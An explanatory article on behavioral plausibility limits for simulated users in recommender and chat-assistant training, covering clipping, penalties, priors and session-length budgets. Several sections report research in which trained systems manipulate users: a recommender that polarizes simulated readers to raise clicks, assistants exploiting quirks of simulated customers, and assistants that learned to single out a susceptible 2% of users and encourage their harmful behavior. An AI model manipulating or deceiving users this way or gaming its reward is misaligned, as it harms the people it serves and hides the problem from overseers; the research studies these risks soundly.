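# Behavioral plausibility limits on engagement and belief change in simulated users

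## Simulated users and exploits that exist only in simulation

A simulated user, or user model, is a program that stands in for a person while engineers train or test a recommender system or chat assistant. It produces clicks, replies, departures and changes of opinion, and the system in training learns from them as it would from a person's, even when no person would react that way. One remedy is a behavioral plausibility limit, which restricts the user model to reactions within the human range, for instance by capping how long a simulated session can last or how far a simulated opinion can move after one article.

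Engineers turn to simulation because access to people is limited. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, note that simulated conversations cost little, can be produced in any number, and spare people from talking to an undertrained assistant. Developers of recommenders also use simulation because their records cover only how people responded to the items an earlier system offered, which gives little basis for predicting how the same people would have responded to a different sequence. Ie, Hsu and colleagues (2019) described this difficulty in *RECSIM*, which introduced Google's platform for building simulated recommender environments. They added that their user models were stylized and that they did not expect anyone to put policies learned on the platform into live service.

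### The training loop

In the loop Ie and colleagues describe, the user model holds a state, which may include interests, satisfaction and the time left in the session. The recommender can observe only some of this state. The policy, which is the system's rule for choosing what to show or say, picks one item or a short list. A choice model turns the user's state and the items on offer into a response, such as a click. A transition model then updates the state, so that interest in a topic rises or falls and the remaining time shrinks. The system receives a reward, a number that depends on the response, and the next round starts from the updated state. If *z* is the user's state, *a* the policy's action and *c* the user's response, each round draws *c*ₜ from p(*c*ₜ | *a*ₜ, *z*ₜ₋₁) and then *z*ₜ from p(*z*ₜ | *z*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ, *c*ₜ). Reinforcement learning runs many rounds and adjusts the policy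 to favor choices that brought high reward.

Chat assistants can learn in the same loop. In Suh and colleagues' experiments, one language model wrote the user's side of conversations of up to five turns. Two others scored each finished conversation from 0 to 10, and the average of their scores was the reward. Suh and colleagues describe the user as the environment's transition function, so the assistant learns how a conversation develops after its replies only from the user model. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) gives the user model a larger role. A frozen model infers each person's habits of engagement from their history and predicts their response to a candidate recommendation, and that prediction supplies the reward.

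The total does not account for whether a real person would react the same way, so a click that results from a careless assumption in the user model adds as much to it as a realistic click.

### Why reward over many steps favors changing the user

A policy that maximizes only the next response treats the user's current state as fixed. When the reward is summed over a whole session, the policy can also raise it by changing the user. According to *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), the system may have an incentive to change the user's opinions if the content it selects influences those opinions and the changed opinions influence the clicks it counts. "Incentive" here means, without implying intention, that some policy that changes the user collects more reward than the policies that don't, so a good enough optimizer will tend to find it.

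*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) traces the incentive to influence users to whose evaluation counts at each step. Let θₜ stand for the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions at step *t*. A click at step *t* reflects the person's state at that moment, so the quantity to maximize is the sum over *t* of R(θₜ), the reward the person would give in that state. The policy's earlier choices help to determine every θₜ after the first. Accepting an early loss can therefore increase the total if it changes the person so that they reward the system more generously from then on. The paper shows that under weak conditions this incentive always appears when the horizon, the number of steps in the sum, is long enough. Shortening the horizon only partly solves the problem, because other incentives to influence the user can then emerge.

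The 2020 paper proposed to break the second condition by rewarding the system for the clicks it would expect from the user's original opinions. A plausibility limit acts on the first condition by restricting how far content can move the simulated user. It doesn't change the reward or how far content can move real people.

### A recommender that polarized its simulated readers

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Evans and Kasirzadeh, 2021) presents a small simulation in which the whole mechanism is visible. A recommender makes 30 successive suggestions to one reader. Each time, it chooses a left-wing, centrist or right-wing news source and receives a reward of 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. The reader's state consists of the probabilities of clicking on an article from each source. The recommender does not observe these probabilities, only how many articles it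 has offered from each source and how many of them the reader has clicked.

One rule in the simulation changes readers' click probabilities. When a left-wing reader receives a right-wing article, their probability of clicking on left-wing articles is multiplied by a random factor between 1.01 and 1.10, with a mean of 1.055. The same applies in reverse to right-wing readers, and centrist readers do not shift. Evans and Kasirzadeh took the idea from research by Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found that large amounts of content from the opposing side can increase political polarization on social media.

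In the simulation, a recommender can gain clicks by exploiting the rule. The "strong left" reader starts with a 0.4 probability of clicking on a left-wing article and a 0.1 probability for each other kind. Showing this reader one right-wing article instead of a left-wing one loses 0.3 expected clicks, but on average it raises the left-wing probability to 0.422. Each later left-wing article then brings 0.022 more expected clicks, so fourteen of them make up for the loss. A 30-step session leaves enough time for this early on but not near the end. A recommender that looked only one step ahead would never make this swap.

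Evans and Kasirzadeh trained the recommender on five readers of different political leanings with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state. They used its simple, non-neural form because it provably converges toward the best policy for the problem. They then ran 10,000 test sessions with each reader. For left-wing readers, the policy spent about the first quarter of the session on centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed the reader's leaning. In the second quarter it recommended mostly right-wing articles, although these readers seldom clicked on them. In the remaining half it recommended mostly left-wing articles, which the readers were now more likely to click. Right-wing readers received the same sequence with left and right swapped. The centrist reader, whose preferences the rule could not shift, received recommendations in proportion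 to their initial preferences. The same phases appeared with four other readers who were not used in training.

Evans and Kasirzadeh call this user tampering. Under their definition, a policy exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it acts differently from the policy that the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on the reader.

The two researchers also tested a crude baseline that recommended at random for the first ten steps and then always chose the source with the best click record. It earned about as much total reward as the trained policy. Its random phase would include about three articles from the opposing side, so it polarized readers a little by accident, but it did not depend on doing so. The tactic of polarizing readers therefore added little reward, yet training converged on it each time the researchers repeated the run.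 A small gain is enough for an optimizer to settle on such a policy if nothing in the reward counts against it.

This 2021 result comes from a very small simulated world, with five training readers and three kinds of article. Evans and Kasirzadeh measured the behavior of a trained policy, but they wrote the readers' behavior themselves. They say they did not intend to simulate polarization accurately.

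### Artifact or susceptibility

A simulator artifact is a reaction of the user model that real people do not have, whereas a genuine susceptibility is one that some real people do have and that a policy could exploit. The training run cannot show which of the two a policy has found, because the policy interacts only with the simulated user.

Several traits of the reader in Evans and Kasirzadeh's simulation look like artifacts. An opposing article shifts the reader even if the reader never opens it, and no shift fades. Every session runs its full 30 steps, so a recommender that shows a long stretch of unwelcome articles loses some clicks but never the reader, whereas a person might close the app. Research on real people gives some support to the direction of the shift, but a reaction that real people have can still be unrealistically large in simulation. At the average factor, twelve opposing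 articles are enough to move the strong-left reader from 0.4 to the simulation's maximum of 0.75 in one sitting.

There is direct evidence that chat assistants' policies exploit quirks of the simulator. *LOGIGEN* (2026) reports an experiment in which customer-service agents trained with the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the customer. One agent's customer ran at a low temperature, which makes a model's replies nearly the same each time, and the other's ran at a high temperature. The agent with the predictable customer earned more reward and earned it sooner. The researchers then tested the agents with a different model, GPT-4.1, as the customer. The score of the agent trained with the predictable customer rose on retail tasks until about training step 600 or 700 and then fell sharply, while its score with DeepSeek-V3.2 held steady. The agent trained with the more varied customer showed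 no such decline. What the first agent learned late in training was evidently specific to DeepSeek-V3.2's way of replying. GPT-4.1 is also a simulated customer, so the experiment does not show how people would have responded.

Suh and colleagues tested two assistants with people, one trained with a language model instructed to play a user and the other with a model they had fine-tuned on messages from real users. The first assistant raised its reward in simulation, but in a study with 283 participants it won only 50.6% (±4.2 points) of comparisons with its own untrained starting version. The second won 58.1%. A gain can disappear outside the simulator without any deliberate-looking trick, because the assistant may have adapted to a user who is easier to deal with than people are. There is good evidence that simulated users are easier. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic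 Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 human participants on the same customer-service tasks. The simulated customers were more cooperative and more uniform, rated the service more favorably, and tended to change course quietly after an agent's mistake where people would push back. *MIMESIS* (2026) likewise found that off-the-shelf language models substantially distort how difficult the interaction is.

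There is also evidence that some simulated users' susceptibility reflects that of real people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chat assistants on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In therapy-like conversations, some simulated users rewarded the assistant for encouraging harmful behavior that already tempted them. When only 2% of users did this, the assistant learned to recognize them from context and encourage them, while behaving properly with the rest. The experiment measured what the assistant learned, but it included no real users, so the claim that such people exist rests on argument. Williams and colleagues concede that their simulated feedback does not represent real users in every setting, but consider it plausible for certain minorities. This argument is fairly strong because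 only a few such people would have to exist for it to hold.

Mistaking a simulation artifact for a real human susceptibility raises a false alarm about manipulation. The 2021 version of Evans and Kasirzadeh's paper concluded that a media recommender built solely with reinforcement learning is "necessarily either unsafe, or almost certainly commercially unviable"; a later version urges significant caution instead. Their causal argument, that such systems can gain by changing what people want, does not depend on the simulation. But their estimate of the effect's strength comes from a multiplier that the simulation's designers picked, so it should not be read as a forecast about real readers.

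The opposite mistake is to dismiss a real danger as a simulator bug. Suppose an engineer sees an assistant flatter an unusually dependent simulated user, decides that nobody behaves like that, and caps the user's reaction at what an average person would show. Flattery no longer raises the reward as much, and the reward curve looks healthier, but some real customers are still that dependent. A policy trained only in the capped simulator may never learn to exploit them, but tests in that simulator can no longer reveal the danger. If the developer later trains on ratings from real users, the incentive to exploit dependent users returns. This case is invented, but the 2% in Williams and colleagues' experiment are the kind of users a cap based on averages would remove.

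Any plausibility limit should be judged by what justifies it and how an optimizer behaves under it. Evans and Kasirzadeh's simulation included such a limit. They capped click probabilities at 0.75 because a reader who clicks on every congenial article seemed unrealistic to them, and they called the cap arbitrary. The recommender still learned to polarize its simulated readers.

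## How a limit is built into a user model

A designer who wants to limit a simulated user must first choose which part of it to restrict. Evans and Kasirzadeh restricted the reader's state by capping click probabilities. They could instead have capped the number of clicks, the length of the session or how far each article could shift that state, and each choice would have changed which tactics worked for the recommender.

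### Where a limit can act

*Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (Krauth, Dean and colleagues, 2020) introduced RecLab, a simulation framework that restricts both a user's state (their preferences) and their response (their ratings). In one of its environments, a user rates a recommended item at their current preference for its topic, plus some random noise. The recommendation then raises that preference by a fixed amount, which limits how fast it can change, and slightly lowers the preference for every other topic. RecLab also cuts off both ratings and preferences at 1 and 5, which limits how far a preference can move.

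If the model capped only the ratings, the hidden preference could climb well past 5 without any visible sign, and the user would keep giving top ratings to that topic long after the recommender had moved on to others.

A limit can also apply to when a session ends. *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems* (2024) simulates users in a music service's onboarding, where the system presents artists to them. At each step, the simulated user chooses whether to select or skip the artist and, separately, whether to continue or stop. A limit on the choice to continue restricts how many rewards a policy can collect, but not how large each one is.

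Finally, the designer can let the user model run freely and accept or reject each finished session as a whole, for instance by rejecting any session in which an opinion moved further than people's opinions do. The effect on training depends on whether the trainer discards rejected sessions or gives them a reward of zero. Suppose that ordinary sessions get a reward of 25 and always pass the check, while sessions that use an exploit get 40 but pass only one time in five. If the trainer discards rejected sessions, the exploit averages 40, so training favors it. Counting them as zero lowers that average to 8, which is less than ordinary sessions get.

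Whole-session filters have two further problems. First, they can require a lot of computation. In *Controllable User Simulation*, Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026) generated up to 512 candidate conversations at a time and kept the one that best matched a requested user profile, yet the matches were close to nil. They were selecting for a profile rather than for plausibility. A plausibility filter that most sessions pass would need little computation, but a strict one could run into the same difficulty. Second, whole-session filters can introduce bias. The paper also proves that a user model becomes biased if it learns from labels that someone assigned after reading the whole conversation. For example, a user may be labeled "ended up frustrated" because the assistant in the records was bad, and a simulated user with that label stays frustrated even when a new assistant answers perfectly.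 A filter on finished sessions also selects by what happened later, so the sessions that survive can misrepresent how users react at each step.

### Hard limits in code and soft limits in prompts

A user model can never cross a hard limit, but it can cross a soft one, either with a penalty or with low probability. When a language model plays the user, whether a limit is hard or soft often depends on whether it is written into the program or the prompt.

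PersuArena, the environment that Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) built for *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, has some limits that the program enforces and others that are only instructions to a language model. The model plays a person whom the policy tries to persuade. The program ends each conversation after six turns in training and ten in testing, or earlier at the third rejection, and no reply can override it. The rules for psychological resistance are instructions. They tell the model to make the simulated person more resistant under pressure, and permanently immune to a strategy that the persuader has used more than twice without progress. No variable tracks trust or resistance, so these rules hold only as far as the model follows them. They may well have some effect, since at least 15% of turns made the simulated person less receptive for every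 persuader that Liu and colleagues evaluated. But that figure doesn't show that any strategy ever became permanently useless.

An experiment by Tennenholtz and colleagues shows that a user model can exceed a limit set in its prompt. Their prompted user model held conversations of 8.62 turns on average, against 4.31 for real users. When they instructed it to respect a strict limit of four turns, the average fell to 4.45, close to the human figure but still above the limit. The simulated users' messages also grew from 68.5 to 92.2 words on average, closer to the real users' 113.3. But the way they made their requests hardly changed. The share of highly detailed requests fell from 41.2% to 38.2%, compared with 11.5% for real users, and the simulated users still refined their requests step by step less than half as often as real users did.

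A designer who wants a hard limit on belief change can store the belief outside the language model, as a number that a formula updates. *Belief Engine* (Yang, Flechtner and colleagues, 2026) does this. A language model extracts the arguments from each message, the formula updates the stance, and a language model then writes a reply that fits the new stance. The program can cap the change in stance exactly, but the language model can still misinterpret the messages.

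### Limits on the policy instead

Some restrictions with similar names and purposes act on the policy rather than the user model. When Liu and colleagues trained their persuader, they penalized it for drifting from its starting model and clipped the size of each training update. Neither measure changes how the simulated person responds to a given message. The action penalty in Virtual Taobao, a simulator of online shoppers, also acts on the policy.

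*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) puts a penalty in the recommender's objective. The penalty grows with the gap between the engagement the chosen items get from the user, whose preferences the recommender has changed, and the engagement they would have gotten under "safe" preferences, such as those the user would have developed with random recommendations. In the paper's simulations, recommenders trained this way avoided manipulative behavior and still generated engagement.

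A penalty of this kind can discourage a policy from exploiting genuine susceptibilities as well as simulator artifacts, although a plausibility limit is meant to prevent only the latter. The penalty also leaves the user model unchanged, so a policy later trained on the same simulated users without the penalty can exploit the same artifacts.

### Clipping, saturation, penalties and priors

Let *d* be the change in opinion that the unrestricted user model would produce after one item, Δ the actual change, and δ the largest change the designer considers plausible. The effects described below are derived from the formulas, not measured on trained policies.

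Clipping is the simplest hard limit:

Δ = max(−δ, min(δ, *d*))

The user model leaves changes between −δ and δ as they are and sets any larger increase to δ and any larger decrease to −δ. With δ = 0.05, an item that would have moved the opinion by 0.06 and one that would have moved it by 0.40 both move it by 0.05. The reward is flat beyond the limit, so training does not push the policy toward stronger items or back toward weaker ones.

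Smooth saturation replaces the sharp corner with a curve:

Δ = δ·tanh(*d*/δ)

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which is close to its input for small values and levels off at 1 and −1. The change approaches δ but never exceeds it, so this too is a hard limit. A raw change of 0.02 becomes 0.019, one of 0.05 becomes 0.038 and one of 0.10 becomes 0.048. The curve reduces plausible changes near the limit as well as implausible ones. An item with a larger raw effect still produces a slightly larger change, so an optimizer can continue to favor the most unrealistic item, though the gain shrinks toward zero.

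A penalty leaves the change alone and reduces the reward. If *r* is the reward before the penalty and λ is the price per unit of excess, the policy receives

*r*′ = *r* − λ·max(0, |*d*| − δ)

This is a soft limit, so a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty. Suppose that each later item gives a reward equal to the opinion and that the shift lasts for the *H* items still to come. An extra unit of change then adds *H* to later reward, so the policy gains by exceeding the limit whenever *H* is greater than λ. With λ = 10, the penalty deters the policy only in roughly the last ten steps. Earlier in the session, the policy does best by pushing the opinion to the end of its scale. Because the simulated opinion actually moves, the rest of the session follows from a state that no person would have reached.

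Squaring the excess penalizes large violations much more heavily, but then a small violation almost always gives the policy a net gain. The policy gains *H* times the excess and loses λ times the excess squared, so its net gain is largest when the excess is *H*/(2λ). With 40 items to come, the designer needs λ = 400 to limit the excess to 0.05.

The right penalty coefficient thus depends on the session length and the scale of the reward, neither of which has anything to do with how people behave. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, object to fixed penalties in deep learning partly for this reason, since a coefficient sets a trade-off rather than the level of the penalized quantity. They criticize penalties on the quantity itself and exempt those that apply only to violations, like the ones above, but a large enough coefficient still has to be found. They prefer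 methods that aim at the limit directly, for example by raising the coefficient while a model violates the limit and lowering it when the model is well within the limit. In one classification task, a model's average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. None of the fixed coefficients they tried hit this target, whereas the adjustable one did under a wide range of settings. They did not test simulated users.

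A prior restricts the user model through probabilities. The designer decides in advance that small changes are common and large ones rare. Let *q*(Δ) be the unrestricted model's distribution over possible changes after an item. The restricted model draws its changes from

*p*(Δ) ∝ *q*(Δ)·exp(−Δ²/2τ²)

where ∝ means "proportional to" and τ sets how quickly large changes become improbable. If *q* is a normal distribution with mean *d* and standard deviation *s*, the new mean is *d*·τ²/(τ² + *s*²). When *s* equals τ, every expected change is half its former size, including the realistic ones. When *s* is small, the prior does very little. With τ = 0.05 and *s* = 0.01, an expected jump of 0.40 only falls to about 0.38. So a prior of this form offers poor protection against an artifact that the user model predicts with confidence, and none at all against a fixed rule in its code.

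A prior lowers the optimizer's reward gradually, in proportion to how rare large changes are. But a large change that is rare at any one step can still be common over a session. If an item has a 2% chance of causing a large, lasting change each time it is shown, a policy that shows it 50 times per session will cause at least one such change in 64% of sessions.

Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, use a prior of another sort. Each simulated agent starts with a stock of imaginary past evidence, whose size κ represents stubbornness. An agent with belief *b* who hears a comment moves to

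*b*′ = (1 − η)*b* + η*e*

where *e*, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the comment supports the proposition, and η shrinks as the stock of evidence grows. Starting from 0.5, a completely one-sided comment takes an agent with κ = 1 to 0.75 and an agent with κ = 16 to only 0.53. A large κ makes every step smaller, and doesn't single out the large ones.

### Per-step and cumulative limits

All of these formulas apply to a single step. A per-step limit requires |Δₜ| ≤ δ at each step *t*, which still allows a total change of up to *T*·δ over *T* steps, so it slows the change but does not restrict where the opinion ends up. At 0.05 per step, ten steps can cover half of a scale from 0 to 1.

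A cumulative limit restricts how much a user's opinion can change over a whole session. If *x*₀ is the starting opinion, *x*ₜ is the opinion at step *t*, and *C* is the largest plausible change over the session, the designer can require |*x*ₜ − *x*₀| ≤ *C*. Alternatively, the designer can cap the sum of the step-by-step changes |Δₜ| at *C*, so that movements back and forth also count toward the limit. The user model must store the starting opinion for the first version, or the total movement so far for the second. If these values are not kept between sessions, a policy that interacts with the same user again can continue shifting the opinion from where the last session ended.

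How much a per-step limit restricts belief change also depends on what counts as a step. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated listener in which each supporting argument multiplies the odds of a belief by 1 + *f*·*v*, where *f* is the argument's force and *v* is how clearly it favors the persuader's side. A language model splits every message into arguments and is instructed to list at most five. If *f*·*v* is 0.3 for each argument, five arguments for the same belief multiply its odds by 3.7, so a single message can raise its probability from 0.5 to 0.79.

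Many user models have no cumulative limit short of complete conviction. In Yang and colleagues' formula, each argument adds or subtracts ln(1 + *s*·*u*), where *s* is the argument's strength and *u* is the agent's openness to new evidence. The stance is tanh(*L*/2), where *L* is the running total, and lies between −1 and 1. With *s* and *u* both at 1, three arguments on the same side move a neutral agent's stance to 0.33, then 0.60, then 0.78. The steps shrink, but enough arguments bring the stance arbitrarily close to 1. Repetition alone does not add to the total, though, because only the stronger of two nearly identical arguments counts.

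Forgetting can limit how far a belief moves in total. In Akbar and colleagues' agents, evidence from earlier comments fades by 30% with each new comment, but the initial stock of evidence (κ) does not fade, which pulls the belief back toward its starting point. Their update rule implies that an agent who starts at 0.5 and hears only one-sided comments levels off near 0.59 if κ = 16 and near 0.88 if κ = 1. Without forgetting, both would approach 1.

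Artifacts can also build up over many steps. Akbar and colleagues had groups of very pliable agents, whose opinions initially averaged 0.50, talk until they agreed. They settled at 0.15 when Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote and read the comments, and at 0.01 when Llama 4 Scout did. Each language model distorted opinions in a consistent direction, and the errors accumulated. Capping how far an opinion can move at each step would delay this drift but not stop it.

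A user model may need both kinds of limit to match how real people's opinions change. Moore and colleagues recorded people's beliefs after every message from a chatbot that argued against their position. Those whose beliefs shifted substantially did most of their shifting early on, then drifted part of the way back. A constant per-step limit loose enough to allow the early shift would also allow an equally large shift at every later turn.

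### One limit for everyone or one per person

The simplest way to set the limit is to use one value for all users. *Proactive Recommendation with Iterative Preference Guidance* (2024) represents users and items as lists of numbers, and after each positive interaction it moves any user's list one-fifth of the way toward the item's.

Belief records from Moore and colleagues are evidence against capping every user at the average shift. In 84 conversations about whether social media are making people stupid, they found two groups of similar size. By the end, one had moved an average of 0.039 in the chatbot's direction and the other 0.437, for an overall average of about 0.23. A cap at 0.23 would allow the first group almost six times their average shift, but would limit the average member of the second group to about half of the shift they reported.

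The alternative is to draw each simulated person's limit from a distribution. Balog and Zhai (2024) argue in *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* that a simulator's parameters should vary in meaningful ways to represent different users. Ie and colleagues' platform can give each user their own time budget, and Akbar and colleagues set κ separately for each agent.

Individual limits also change how much reward a policy can gain. A policy that cannot tell users apart receives the average reward over tight and loose limits, so its reward shows no single threshold. If it can recognize the more impressionable users from their replies, it can use its strongest material only on them, as the assistants in Williams and colleagues' experiment did with the susceptible 2%. This targeting is an artifact unless some real people are as impressionable as the simulated users at the upper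 end of the distribution.

### An invented user

The effect of a cap is easy to calculate in a made-up case. A simulated user has an opinion *x* that starts at 0.5, cannot fall below 0, and is capped at 1. A policy shows this user 50 items, one after another, and each item earns a reward equal to the value of *x* before the item changes it.

There are two types of item. An ordinary item raises *x* by 0.02. A faulty item raises it by 0.40, because of a mistake in the user model, and no real person would react that way. The designer then adds a per-step cap of 0.05 by clipping. The first three steps look like this:

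| Items shown | Reward from item 1 | Reward from item 2 | Reward from item 3 | *x* after item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with or without the cap | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Faulty, without the cap | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Faulty, with the cap | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

The cap raises the number of faulty items needed to take the user's opinion to its maximum from two to ten. It doesn't affect ordinary items, which move the opinion by only 0.02, less than the cap allows. Even with the cap, a faulty item moves the opinion two and a half times as far as an ordinary one.

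## Limits on session length and attention

The user in the invented example always sees 50 items, however good or bad they are. The simplest limit on a session is a fixed maximum number of steps. A designer can also give the simulated user a budget of time or patience that items use up, or a probability of leaving after each item. A model can learn this probability from records of real users.

All three devices can produce sessions that average 50 items, but they differ in how far a policy can extend them. With a fixed maximum of 50, no policy can extend the session, but bad recommendations don't shorten it either, and Evans and Kasirzadeh's readers likewise stay for all 30 steps. A budget of 200 units allows 50 items if each uses 4 units, but if some items use fewer, a policy can extend the session by recommending those. A constant 2% chance of leaving after each item gives an average of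 50 items with no maximum, and about one session in twenty runs past 150. If pleasing items lower that chance to 0.2%, the average rises to 500.

### A time budget with refunds

Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, introduced SlateQ, a training method for recommenders that show several items at once. They tested it on a simulated user who starts each session with 200 units of time. A document that the user opens costs 4 units, and a list from which the user opens nothing costs 0.5. After each opened document, the user gets some time back:

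refund = (0.9/3.4)·4·*S*

Here *S* is the document's appeal. It can combine the user's interest in the topic with the document's quality, but in the experiments it was quality alone. The net cost of a document is therefore about 4 − 1.06·*S*. If every document had the same quality and the user opened one from each list, sessions would have these lengths:

| Quality *S* | Net cost per document | Documents per session |
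|---|---|---|
| −3 | 7.18 | 28 |
| 0 | 4.00 | 50 |
| 2 | 1.88 | 107 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 243 |
| 3.4 | 0.40 | 500 |

Quality can fall outside this range. Ie and colleagues drew it from a normal distribution whose mean ranged from −3 for the worst topic to 3 for the best. A document with negative quality uses more than 4 units of the budget, because its refund is negative. At a quality of about 3.78 the refund equals the full 4 units, and above that each document adds time to the budget. The paper describes the refund as always smaller than the amount used, but the formula alone doesn't ensure this. If quality had a standard deviation of 1 within each topic, about 22% of documents in the best topic would be above 3.78. So a budget that allows 50 documents at a quality of 0 allows 500 at a quality of 3.4, and sets no limit for a policy that can keep finding documents above 3.78.

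The trained policies did not come close to such sessions. Random lists earned an average return of 159.2, and the best trained policy earned 174.6. The size of these returns suggests that they count the 4 units of each opened document, in which case the improvement was from about 40 documents to 44. The average quality was still −0.31, so on balance the refund formula shortened these sessions. The recommender had little choice of content because it picked three documents at each step from ten drawn at random, and the user, who could not see quality in advance, chose among the three by topic. A policy could use the refund much more if it could choose freely from a large catalog, or if the quality score wrongly rated some worthless clips at 3.4.

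Ie and colleagues also tested a version that limits attention within each list. The user reads down the list and is 0.65 times as likely to look at each position as at the one before it, so the third document gets about 42% of the attention that the first gets. A policy therefore gains little from the documents it puts at the bottom, however much time the user has left.

Chakrabarty and Pal (2025), in *Time-Constrained Recommendations*, gave simulated shoppers a limited amount of time, none of which they could get back. They predicted clicks with a model trained on shopping records from Alibaba, but did not base the time limits on data. They drew shoppers' time budgets from an assumed distribution and set the time needed to evaluate each item to a random number between 0 and 100 seconds, regardless of the item. An item earned no reward if evaluating it took more time than the shopper had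 left. In their formula, only clicked items use up time, so a shopper can look at and skip any number of items without using any time.

A budget like this rewards a policy for choosing items that are quick to evaluate. In Chakrabarty and Pal's preliminary results, policies that gave more weight to future reward fitted more items into the shopper's time. With one of the two training methods, they also got significantly more clicks when budgets were small or medium. The policies evidently responded to the budget, but because the evaluation times were invented, the experiment doesn't show how long real shoppers take.

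### Patience in KuaiSim

*KuaiSim* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is a simulator built from the records of Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. One module, trained on the records, predicts clicks, likes and other responses to a list of videos. A leave module starts each user with patience equal to the maximum session length. Patience falls at every step, and faster when the recommendations are poor. The user leaves when too little remains. A return module then sets the number of days until the next session.

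The text and the pseudocode describe the leave module inconsistently. The pseudocode subtracts the reward from the user's patience, which would make satisfied users leave sooner. The published results fit the text better, since the policies with higher average reward also kept users slightly longer.

Session length in KuaiSim depends mostly on settings the experimenter chooses: the user's starting patience, how quickly it falls, and the level at which the user leaves. Zhao and colleagues also ran the simulator on MovieLens, a collection of film ratings. They treated everything a user did in one day as a session, which gave about 6 interactions per session in the Kuaishou records and 60 in MovieLens. With trained policies, simulated sessions lasted 14.0 to 15.0 steps on the Kuaishou data and 13.5 to 13.7 on MovieLens. A step is a whole list of items, so these numbers are not directly comparable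 with the records, but the simulation did not reproduce the tenfold difference between the two datasets.

KuaiSim's return module draws the gap between sessions from a geometric distribution, in which the user has the same chance of returning on each day, and better recommendations raise that chance. Zhao and colleagues capped the gap at ten days because almost no returns in the records came later, but users who never came back have no return time to record. Every simulated user comes back within ten days, so a policy can never lose one permanently. A policy can also gain from more frequent visits even when session length is capped.

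Si and Wei (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets*, rewrote the leave module so that session length depends directly on users' responses. Patience falls by *p* if at least one item in the list gets a positive response and by a larger amount, *q*, if none does. The session ends when less than 1 unit of patience remains. They also found that simulated clicks varied little from user to user, while likes depended more on each user's preferences. They ran experiments with each as the reward.

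Si and Wei's simulated users lose *p* units of patience for each successful list and *q* for each failed one. With *p* = 1 and *q* = 2, the recommenders they tested kept users for an average of 18.8 to 20 steps. With *p* = 0.4 and the same *q*, the range was 41.2 to 48. The two maxima match a starting patience of 20 units, which lasts for 20 successful lists when *p* is 1 and 48 when *p* is 0.4. If every list failed, the session would end after 10 steps. Changing the assumed value of *p* thus more than doubled session length, and many policies reached the new maximum. In one setting with lists of five videos, all six methods averaged exactly 48 steps.

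The ceiling is easy to reach because the simulated users respond to so many videos. They clicked on about 65% of the Kuaishou videos. If those clicks were independent, only about one in 190 five-video lists would get no click. They also disliked 50% to 57% of the videos, although dislikes are the rarest response Zhao and colleagues charted from the real records. A single positive response keeps the user's patience from dropping, so a simulated user can dislike most of a list and stay as long as one who enjoys all of it. Real users who disliked half the videos would presumably close the app well before the forty-eighth list.

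### A learned probability of leaving

*Beyond States* (Friese, Kruff and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that a user ends a search session, based on the behavior of people using search engines. After each action, its model gives a probability for every possible next action, such as reading another result, clicking, entering a new query or ending the session. These probabilities depend on features such as the current result's position, the time spent so far, the number of documents already clicked and how well the current result matches the query. A simpler model uses constant probabilities.

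In all three datasets Friese and colleagues used, the features helped the model predict what people did next. The evidence on when people leave is weaker, because one dataset does not record when sessions ended and participants in another had a fixed ten minutes for their task. The simulation also took its queries from the real session and stopped if the simulated user asked for another after these ran out. As Friese and colleagues point out, this makes simulated sessions shorter on average than real ones, so their length partly reflects the design of the test.

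Another weakness of a learned probability of leaving is that, if it depends on the content, a policy trained against it can choose content that lowers it. The model will also assign a probability to situations absent from its data, such as a hundred excellent results in a row, and that probability may be close to zero. The designer can add a fixed maximum session length, but then has to decide how long a real session can plausibly be.

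### What counts as a session

Logs usually record what people click on and watch, but not the moment they decide to leave, so analysts tend to end a session after a set period without activity. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026), a field experiment on a chatbot platform, used 30 minutes. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) used 181 seconds for TikTok. A ten-minute break would start a new session under the second rule but not the first.

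The TikTok researchers derived their cutoff from logs of how long each video stayed on screen, which could include time when nobody was watching. They fitted two overlapping distributions to these durations, one for viewing and one for breaks, and placed the cutoff where a duration was equally likely to come from either. About 96% of durations were at or below it. Researchers still have to choose how to derive a cutoff from data. *Beyond Screen Time* (2026) applied three published ways of separating brief from sustained phone use to the same data and got three different thresholds. The differences were modest, but published descriptions were too vague for a reader to tell whether two studies had found different behavior or had only classified it differently.

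The exact cutoff may matter little for comparisons between groups. In the chatbot experiment, a persona with a more relational style increased the number of sessions by 7.3% with a 60-minute cutoff and 7.1% with a 90-minute one, and total session time by 11.4% and 10.7%, respectively. But a plausibility limit depends on the length of the session itself, and a longer cutoff produces longer sessions by joining neighboring ones. The total number of chat rounds a person completed did not depend on the cutoff, so a cumulative limit per day or week would be less sensitive to this choice than a limit per session.

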